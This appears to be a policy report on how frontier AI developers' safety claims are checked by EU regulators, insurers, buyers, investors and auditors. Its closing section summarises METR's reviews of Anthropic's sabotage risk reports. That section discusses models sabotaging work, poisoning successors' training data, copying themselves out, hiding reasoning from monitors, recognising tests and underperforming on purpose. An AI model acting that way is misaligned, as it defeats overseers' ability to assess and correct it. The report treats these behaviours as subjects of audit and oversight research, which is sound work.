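If officials doubt the claim about version 3, they can start by asking for all 200 transcripts. The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out its power to request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A lawyer can reply for the company, but the company is still responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

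If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request access to the model and its source code. If the experts let version 3 work for longer on each attack and it succeeded 12% of the time, the developer's 4% would still be accurate for its own test, but its conclusion about the tier would be wrong.

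Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission could then ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act intentionally or through negligence, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model, or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It could use the word "incomplete" against a developer that sent 150 good transcripts and withheld the other 50.

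### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used these powers within a month to send its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 instead links that figure to the safety and security questions, so it's unclear how many companies had to answer them.

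The requests came a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, compared with 15 days under California's current law.

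etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. To the same end, the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing these models, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Having its own environments would make it less dependent on the developers' results.

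On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. A request doesn't show that a company has broken the law, and the Commission may well find some of the answers satisfactory. The AI Office has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and national authorities.

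### Confidential or public reports

A confidential report can safely contain more than a public one. A developer can share transcripts with the AI Office that show its model breaking into a network, but publishing them would teach attackers how to do the same. The developer may also be franker about a weak safeguard if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't see the report.

Confidential reports still carry some security risk, because an office that holds every developer's unredacted reports is an attractive target for spies. But keeping the reports in a well-protected office is much safer than publishing them on a website.

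The main drawback is that everyone else has to trust the AI Office to read the reports well. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a July 2025 statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the Code's text. They also worried that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. The office did not yet have its scientific panel at the time. If the staff are still overstretched, a careless report could go unread for months.

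Outsiders can do some of this work if the claims are public. The Midas Project might never have questioned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex if OpenAI had sent its framework and system card only to a regulator. But the group couldn't settle the question without OpenAI's internal evidence, which the AI Office could have requested.

Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies. Suppose one developer sets its top cyber risk tier at 10% of attacks and another sets it at 40%. The AI Office can see the difference and ask about it, but a hospital choosing between the two models may read only that both companies found their cyber risk acceptable.

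A developer could also raise its threshold from 10% to 40% without customers noticing. It would have to explain the change to the AI Office and might have to update its public summary, but the Code doesn't clearly require the summary to include the threshold. California's law would require a large developer to publish such a change.

The missing training summaries are a small piece of evidence in favor of publication, because anyone could check a company's website and see that the summary wasn't there. If a developer fails to send a Model Report, only the developer and the AI Office will know. The Commission could easily fix this by publishing a list of the models with reports and the date of each update, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

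Outsiders have almost no direct evidence on how good the Model Reports are. They should be better than published system cards, because the Code requires details, such as sample material from the tests, that Reed and colleagues found missing from three developers' reports. But developers may interpret "appropriate" and "high-level" loosely, as the platforms did with their risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. Researchers could at least read the public versions of those assessments.

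Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for audit reports, in which the public gets a summary or redacted version while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full text. Developers' own reports could be shared the same way. For now, an auditor working for a customer or an insurer has no right to see a Model Report. The AI Office has to keep the report confidential, so the auditor must ask the developer for a copy.

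## Disclosure required by industry bodies, insurers, buyers and investors

An insurer that can't read a developer's confidential report to the AI Office can still question the developer directly and refuse to insure it if it won't answer. Customers, investors and outside evaluators can set similar conditions. None of these parties needs a statute to do this, but they have leverage only if they can withhold something the developer wants.

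| Who asks | What the developer has to state | What it loses by refusing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry bodies and sponsors of voluntary pledges | How it manages risk, mostly in its own words | Some reputation | Usually nobody |
| Outside evaluators | What access it gave them, and on what terms | An independent opinion to show customers | The evaluators, as far as their access allows |
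| Insurers | Answers to a questionnaire | Cover, or a lower premium | The insurer, often only after a loss |
| Government and business buyers | Whatever the contract specifies | The sale | The buyer, if it has the staff |
| Investors in public companies | Material risks, in an official filing | Access to the stock market | Banks and lawyers before the sale, and courts after it |

### Industry bodies and voluntary pledges

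The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described how its members use outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It gives three purposes:

- **Confirmation:** the assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design, or following its reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
- **Robustness:** the assessor tests a safety claim with methods that she chooses herself.
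- **Supplementation:** the assessor provides expertise the developer lacks, for example by designing a biology test.

An assessor who designs a developer's biology test is working as a consultant. If the developer later hires her to confirm the result, she will be reviewing her own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

The report's discussion of confirmation is the most useful part for auditors. To review a developer's reasoning, the assessor needs the developer's specific safety claims, the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, and the conditions under which it holds. She then looks for mistakes, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there isn't one. If she has time to repeat only some of the tests, she should usually pick those whose results were surprising or close to a threshold.

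A developer that gave an assessor all this would have made many checkable claims. But the report only describes what members do or are considering, and doesn't set a standard. Developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how much the assessor examines, and a member that never hires one isn't breaking any rule. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

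Governments have obtained broader pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models, so a company could keep that promise by writing that no outsiders were involved.

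By late 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. That is a fairly good result for a pledge with no penalties, and it gave California something to build on when SB 53 required large developers to comply with their frameworks. But nobody had the job of checking whether the companies followed their frameworks.

In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of what it called the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a long questionnaire about how companies follow the code, and it published the first answers in late April. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Japanese companies such as NEC and KDDI that few people would call frontier developers. The OECD doesn't verify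 the answers. They are useful to an auditor mainly because the companies answered the same questions, so she can see which of them gave figures and which described their values instead.

A company can join another voluntary framework without making any new claims. Anthropic (2025) reports considerable overlap between the frameworks it has joined, and saves work by covering them together in a single account organised by subject.

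### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company agreed to:

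- build internal controls that monitor its models in training and in use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the job of making sure the controls work
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended"
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

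Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the company's controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer intends its staff to read security alerts within 24 hours. If they always do, the auditor can correctly report that the control operates as intended, even though an agent could have spent 23 hours on the open internet before anyone looked. If the developer never wrote down how fast its staff should read the alerts, the auditor can't tell whether the control operates as intended.

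Accountants deal with this problem when they examine the security of cloud companies for a report called SOC 2. The company first writes a description of its system and asserts that its controls meet published criteria. The accountant then tests the controls, and in the more demanding version the tests cover several months. The accord doesn't call for a written description or name any criteria. Its four commitments also don't call for the auditor to judge whether the controls are good enough or whether the company's system cards are accurate.

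The companies promised to meet to set standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps. For now, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, there is no common auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings. Customers might therefore never learn of a bad report, even though directors could act on it.

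The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump described it as "morally binding". A state could perhaps argue that a company deceived its customers by promising controls it never built, as California argues about OpenAI's earlier assurances. The state would then have to prove that the controls weren't "robust".

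It will also be hard to tell whether the accord changed anything. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators, after a series of incidents. A new outside audit at a company that had no such plans would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

### The terms that evaluators set

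Evaluators can also refuse to work for a developer unless it accepts their conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, including what access evaluators need, how independent they must be, and what they may publish. The standard helps readers as well as evaluators, because a result means little to readers who don't know who paid for the test or whether the developer could block publication.

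In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard's rules on independence have serious gaps. He imagines an evaluator whose sister still works at the company being tested, whose father funds both that company and the evaluator's organisation, and who gets a job offer from the company during the test. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check doesn't cover pending job offers, recent employment or past consulting. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

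He is a harsh critic of the forum, and an evaluator with some of these connections might still do honest work. But calling an evaluator "independent" is a claim, and readers need details to check it. The forum could close several of the gaps by asking for more disclosure, such as every job and consulting contract in the past three years.

He also worries that an evaluator may soften a report so that the developer invites her back, and more disclosure wouldn't remove that worry. An evaluator of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients and can't do her job without access to their models, so losing one would matter much more to her than to an accountant with 200 clients.

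In September 2026 the forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It asks developers to use several evaluator organisations that no frontier developer owns, governs or pays according to their findings. It says the evaluators should keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings, access and terms of work.

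OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced two months later, meet some of these conditions. OpenAI chose four organisations, and readers know a fair amount about the terms. But Apollo can't freely publish what employees tell it, which fits poorly with the letter's call for transparency. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed the condition on editorial control, because OpenAI had to approve the text. Evaluators have so far accepted weaker terms than those in the letter, presumably because they learn more from limited access than from none.

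The way evaluators are funded adds to the imbalance. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for evaluators as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators could then criticise one developer without losing a fee from it. They would still depend on the industry as a whole for money, and the fund couldn't make a developer give them access.

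### Insurers

An insurer has a direct interest in whether a safety claim is true, because it may have to pay if the claim is false. It can also avoid the question by refusing to cover AI. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies.

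An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask how a company tests its models. But exclusions leave companies looking for cover elsewhere, and a specialist insurer can ask for detailed answers before selling it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Its requirements include written plans for security breaches and harmful outputs, and regular tests by outsiders. One early customer was ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. A certificate backed by an insurance policy helps such businesses reassure cautious corporate customers.

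### A claim about response time

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of insurance against damage its AI agents do to other companies. In a questionnaire, the insurer asks how quickly the developer deals with incidents, and the developer answers that it responds to critical ones within an hour.

The insurer can't price that answer, because "respond" might mean only that somebody opens an email. It asks the developer to promise that staff will cut off an agent's network access within 60 minutes of the first automatic alert, at any time of day. The policy makes this a condition of cover, and the developer gets $1 million off an annual premium of $5 million.

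Before the policy starts, the insurer sends an auditor. The developer shows her a list of 24 incidents from the past year and says it dealt with each within an hour. She compares the list with the raw alert log and finds that the developer started the clock only when an engineer opened a ticket. Six of the incidents took between three and nine hours from the first alert, all of them at night or at weekends. She then triggers an unannounced test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and waits four hours for a response. She reports that the claim is false. The developer hires a night shift, passes a second test and gets its policy.

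Five months later the developer drops the night shift to save money and doesn't tell the insurer. At 2:10 one Sunday morning, an alert shows that an agent has reached the internet. Staff cut it off at 8:40, by which time it has done $30 million of damage to another company's systems. That company demands the money from the developer, which files a claim with its insurer. The insurer reads the alert log, sees that six and a half hours passed between the alert and the cutoff, and refuses to pay.

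The developer's statement was true at the time, so the insurer relies on the broken condition. If the developer had lied on the questionnaire and nobody had checked, the insurer could have tried to cancel the policy from its start date. Travelers, an American insurer, tried this in 2022 after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, a manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had wrongly stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

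If the log shows that the agent did all its damage in the first 20 minutes, the hypothetical developer has one good argument left: cutting the agent off after an hour wouldn't have helped. English law can prevent an insurer from relying on a breach of a condition if the breach couldn't have made the loss more likely in the circumstances. The rules differ among American states. The parties therefore need evidence of when the damage occurred as well as when the staff reacted.

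The timing of the check matters for honesty too. A false answer on the questionnaire would save the developer $1 million a year. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of needing to make a $30 million claim. If the insurer always discovers the lie after a loss, lying costs the developer this much a year on average:

0.05 × $30 million = $1.5 million

That is more than the discount. If the insurer discovers only half of such lies, the expected cost is $750,000 and lying is profitable. The insurer also has a much stronger reason to investigate after receiving a $30 million claim than before. If it waits until then to check, it may protect its own money, but it won't have prevented the damage. The company whose systems the agent damaged could also go unpaid if the developer can't afford the bill.

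Insurers have little leverage over frontier developers because most of them could afford to go without insurance. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites company figures showing that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A $100 million policy is less than a thousandth of that. Anthropic would care more about cover for a catastrophe, but may not be able to buy any. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to insure harm on that scale.

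Insurers are therefore more likely to get checkable claims from smaller companies that build products on frontier models. Those companies may pass some of the insurer's questions on to the developer. For example, an insurer could ask a hospital which version of a model it uses and what evidence it has that the filters work, and the hospital might have to ask the developer.

### Government and business buyers

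A large customer can write the safety claim it wants into the contract and stop paying if the claim turns out to be false. Governments seem especially able to do this, because they buy a lot and can issue one set of rules to all their agencies.

The US government has used procurement this way, though mainly for political neutrality and accuracy. Office of Management and Budget memo M-26-04 requires federal agencies to ensure that the language models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral, and tells them to collect documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from vendors. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* objects that relying on a vendor's own evaluation does not solve the problem of self-certification. Forum AI sells independent tests of political bias, so it would benefit if agencies agreed. Its objection is still a good one, because an agency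 that only collects documents can confirm that a vendor has a model card but not that the card is accurate.

The same method would work for other claims. An agency could require a vendor to state how often its coding agent took actions outside its permissions in a named test. The agency could also reserve the right to repeat the test. Judging by the memo's rules on neutrality, vendors would supply the paperwork, and its quality would depend on whether agencies had staff qualified to read it.

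Governments can also use their buying power for purposes that have little to do with safety claims. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its tools be used in certain offensive operations, according to a Politico report cited in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic has since listed unfavourable treatment in public procurement as a business risk. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it used the models, which suggests a powerful buyer won't always push a developer towards stronger safeguards.

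Private companies have more varied interests, and some of them ask developers questions. That may help explain why developers selling mainly to businesses did so much better on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Business customers have been questioning cloud companies for longer. Many won't sign a contract with a cloud company until they have seen its SOC 2 report, though no law requires most of those reports. But these customers usually have several suppliers to choose from, and a supplier without a report loses sales to one that has it.

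### Investors and securities law

Investors in a company that sells shares to the public have the strongest legal position of any private group that demands information, because a statute punishes false answers. Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had declared the statement effective on 18 November and that it had priced its shares at $83. Trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81 billion and was the largest initial public offering on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

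OpenAI filed confidentially for its own public offering in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It has since put the plan on hold. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing this year "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety. Confidential filing lets SEC staff comment on a draft before the public sees it. Investors and auditors can't compare OpenAI's draft with its system cards until the company goes ahead with the offering, and if it stays private, it never has to publish the draft.

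Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the banks and their lawyers a strong reason to question a company's claims before the sale.

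The sums can be very large. Suppose a court found that Anthropic had made a false statement about its safeguards, and that the truth had reduced the value of its shares by 10%, or $8.30 each. For the 980 million shares in the offering, the loss would be:

980 million × $8.30 ≈ $8.1 billion

The company could reduce what it owes by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Even so, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is only $1 million per violation.

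The size of the penalty affects what companies write. A company protects itself from lawsuits by warning investors about everything that could go wrong, and most of the warnings contain the word "may" or "could". Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, for example, that Anthropic warns its filters and monitoring may be circumvented, go out of date or be disabled by accident, a warning that is true of every developer, including the most careful one.

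A warning like this can still be misleading if the event has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with claims that Facebook had warned that users' data could be misused when it already knew that this had happened. An auditor can therefore treat "may be disabled by accident" as a reason to search the logs. If a filter was off for nine days in August and the company knew, the filing might have misled investors even though it was literally true.

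Some statements in Anthropic's filing are more specific than that. Anthropic reports that a hacking group, which it says was backed by the Chinese state, used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets in 2025. It also states that how it verifies customers depends on how they access the model. An auditor could check both statements against the company's records.

The filing can also help an auditor question the company's more optimistic documents. According to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, Anthropic told investors that its models may detect when it is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. If a system card reports that a model behaved well in a test, she can ask how much the company discounted the result because the model may have detected the test.

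Nobody has to verify the safety claims in the filing before the shares go on sale. SEC staff review whether a company has made the required disclosures, but declaring a registration statement effective doesn't mean they have found it accurate. The accountants audit the financial statements, not the company's account of its models. The banks investigate, but they don't publish what they find.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would give up for safety, to make Anthropic look like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus on the risks to everyone other than investors. The website The State of AI makes a related point, that securities law is written as if the worst outcome were a financial loss. A company has to disclose what would matter to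 a reasonable investor. An accident that hurt many people would usually matter to investors too, because it would lead to lawsuits and new regulation. But the worst accidents might leave no shareholders to sue, and users' emotional dependence on a chatbot might increase revenue for years before it cost shareholders anything.

### When private rules work

Private groups can act faster than legislatures. The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions for embedded evaluators in the same month that executives called for them, while California's proposals from November still need the legislature's approval. Specialists can also write more detailed requirements. STREAM, written by biologists and evaluators, asks how a developer graded a virology test. An insurer can put a 60-minute limit into one contract without deciding whether it would suit every company, and can change the limit at the next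 renewal if it proves to be a mistake.

Steam boiler insurance is probably the most encouraging precedent. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine boilers before it would cover them. It had thousands of potential customers, few of whom could afford an explosion, and boilers exploded often enough for it to learn which faults mattered. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, some with so much cash that an insurer would have little leverage over them, and no history of comparable catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

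A buyer faces a similar problem when one developer's model is much better than the rest. Suppose the best model is worth $5 million a year to a hospital group, but its developer won't answer the group's safety questions. A rival will answer them, but its model is worth $4 million a year. If the answers are worth $500,000 to the group, it should still buy the best model. If the rival's model were worth $4.8 million, the group should choose the rival. Private demands therefore work better when the leading models are close in value, and when buyers value the answers highly.

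There is some evidence that dissatisfied buyers switch developers. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' disappointment with several of its models and to OpenAI's impressive new one, and he also mentions problems with how one of Anthropic's models retains data. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in those three months. Customers seem to have cared about product quality and their own data, so a developer would have good reason to answer questions about either. Nobody has shown that customers left because a developer wouldn't describe its weapons tests.

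The main limit on private rules is probably that they serve the interests of those who set them. An insurer, a hospital or a shareholder wants to avoid its own losses and will pay for claims from developers that help it do so. People who might die in a biological weapons attack aren't parties to any of these contracts, so they rely on governments, or on private groups whose interests happen to match theirs.

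Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to set up a body that could write common rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA to deal with the public. Unless Congress made membership of the AI body a condition of selling models, a developer could leave rather than answer a question it objected to.

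## How an auditor gets from a claim to a conclusion

A developer can leave a private standards body, but Illinois will soon require large AI developers to hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on these developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

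The audits start in 2028, so there are no audit reports to judge yet. The closest thing to a trial run is the series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR began in 2025.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of California's disclosure duties and applies them to the same large frontier developers. It requires each of these developers to hire an outside party every year to audit whether it has complied.

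The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having employed or hired experts in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The act doesn't define "financial interest", and it's unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. It also doesn't license auditors, penalise careless ones, or stop a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote a harsh report.

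The auditor is entitled to all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the act. California's law gives her no such right. But the developer can make her read sensitive files on its premises and restrict her from copying them or taking notes. These restrictions are sensible for a file that would help somebody steal a model, but she would struggle to compare 400 test logs with a system card from memory. The act also mentions only "materials", so a developer could argue that she has no right to question its staff or test the model herself.

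She then has to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied". Suppose the developer promised in its framework that an outside laboratory would test every new model for biological weapons risks before release. The developer released four models in 2028, but the laboratory's records show tests of only three. The developer explains that the fourth was a smaller version of one the laboratory had already tested. If the auditor considers this a material deviation, she must describe it, give the developer's reason and add any recommendations, for example that the developer should state in its framework when a smaller version needs its own test. She could still find that the developer had substantially complied, because the act doesn't define the phrase. If the developer had promised outside tests only "where appropriate", she would probably have had no deviation to report.

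The audit covers only the section of the act that contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk, and the ban on false statements. The duty to report a critical incident within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer handles incidents as its framework describes, but wouldn't have to check whether it reported them to the state.

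The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough power. She could look for a release that a safety manager opposed and find out whether the manager was overruled. This part of the audit depends least on the developer's wording, because she can judge what happened without a precise promise from the developer.

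Finally, the lead auditor signs a report that lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a "high-level summary" of the findings. The developer writes that summary, so careful readers should read the report itself. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. One clause lets them request access to the report but still allows redactions, while another implies they might hold an unredacted version. Officials and developers may disagree about which clause prevails.

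Outsiders should at least be able to tell when an audit is missing. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly statement identifying themselves, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed. New York City has no such list for its hiring law.

| Step | Documents the developer must already have written |
|---|---|
| Choosing an auditor | None |
| Getting access | The framework and transparency reports, though she can ask for other records too |
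| Judging compliance | The framework, transparency reports and risk summaries for the state |
| Describing deviations | Mostly the framework |
| Assessing internal controls | Partly the framework, which has to describe internal governance |
| Signing and publishing the report | None |

### A clean report on a weak framework

Illinois, like California, lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a clean report may be little evidence that a model is safe. If a framework requires extra safeguards only for a model that can shut down a national power grid without human help, the developer could comply fully even if its latest model can break into most hospital networks. The act calls for recommendations from the auditor on how the developer can comply better, but not on whether the threshold is sensible.

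The act requires an auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards. ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for this kind of work, requires her to consider whether the criteria are suitable, which includes being relevant, complete and neutral. She could object that the power grid threshold is unsuitable. The developer would reply that the legislature told it to write its own thresholds.

The ban on false statements is more promising because it doesn't depend on the framework. If the developer writes in a system card that its model poses little risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, the auditor has to consider whether that claim is materially false, however weak the framework's threshold is. But the developer can avoid this test by leaving the claim out. It must summarise its risk assessments and their results in its transparency report, but it could do so truthfully by stating that no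 model reached the threshold.

### METR's review of a claim about sabotage

METR's first review of a risk report shows how an auditor works when a developer volunteers a lot to check. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) claimed that there was a very low, but not quite negligible, risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later impose on itself.

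Nobody can look up "very low" in a log, so the useful claims were the smaller ones underneath. Anthropic described nine routes by which a model could do this kind of damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company, and argued that each contributed little risk. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, then one of its most capable models:

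- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks.
- On complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

For each claim, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses whether Anthropic presented enough evidence and reasoned soundly, and states whether METR agreed. METR used its own criteria because no law or industry standard defined an acceptable risk of sabotage.

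The review took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by another team at Anthropic, samples from tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a danger threshold. It also had permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

METR then listed the assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to respond to them in writing. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test. Another was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model during training for writing down scheming or deceptive thoughts. A model penalised for this may learn to stop writing such thoughts down, and its written reasoning would then look innocent whatever it was doing.

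Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

This is probably the best example of a specific claim making an audit more useful. METR could hardly have discovered the problem by questioning the finished model, and Anthropic apparently hadn't noticed it either. No one had a reason to check until someone committed to an answer. The correction also depended on Anthropic's honesty, since METR would have struggled to show that the first answer was wrong.

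METR tried to reduce that dependence. It asked that employees be able to read Anthropic's answers. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one person, who didn't contradict the answers in any important way.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion and with its assessment of all nine routes, but only "mostly" agreed with its claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It thought Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning, or recognise a test, by something like instinct, without writing it down. Anthropic had limited its claim about hidden reasoning to "complex" tasks without defining how complex. METR suggested stating the length of task on which the model would be unable to hide its reasoning, which would have let a tester try to disprove the claim.

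METR also couldn't verify some facts. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor, partly by estimating the increase in effective computing power used to train it. METR saw the estimate and some of the method, but couldn't directly check the figure. Outside readers know even less, because METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions.

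Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic also reviewed the text before publication. It made no changes.

### The reviews of 2026

METR's next review covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared a draft of its report in February 2026, answered more than two dozen questions and revised the report in March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor wouldn't have that evidence before a release.

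METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as artificial. METR also complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do, and had never specified how often a model would have to misbehave for that to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a figure, no test result could have shown that Anthropic's claim about the model's goals was wrong.

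Anthropic's main evidence about the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them thought better tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the system card and found that three employees had originally thought this likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

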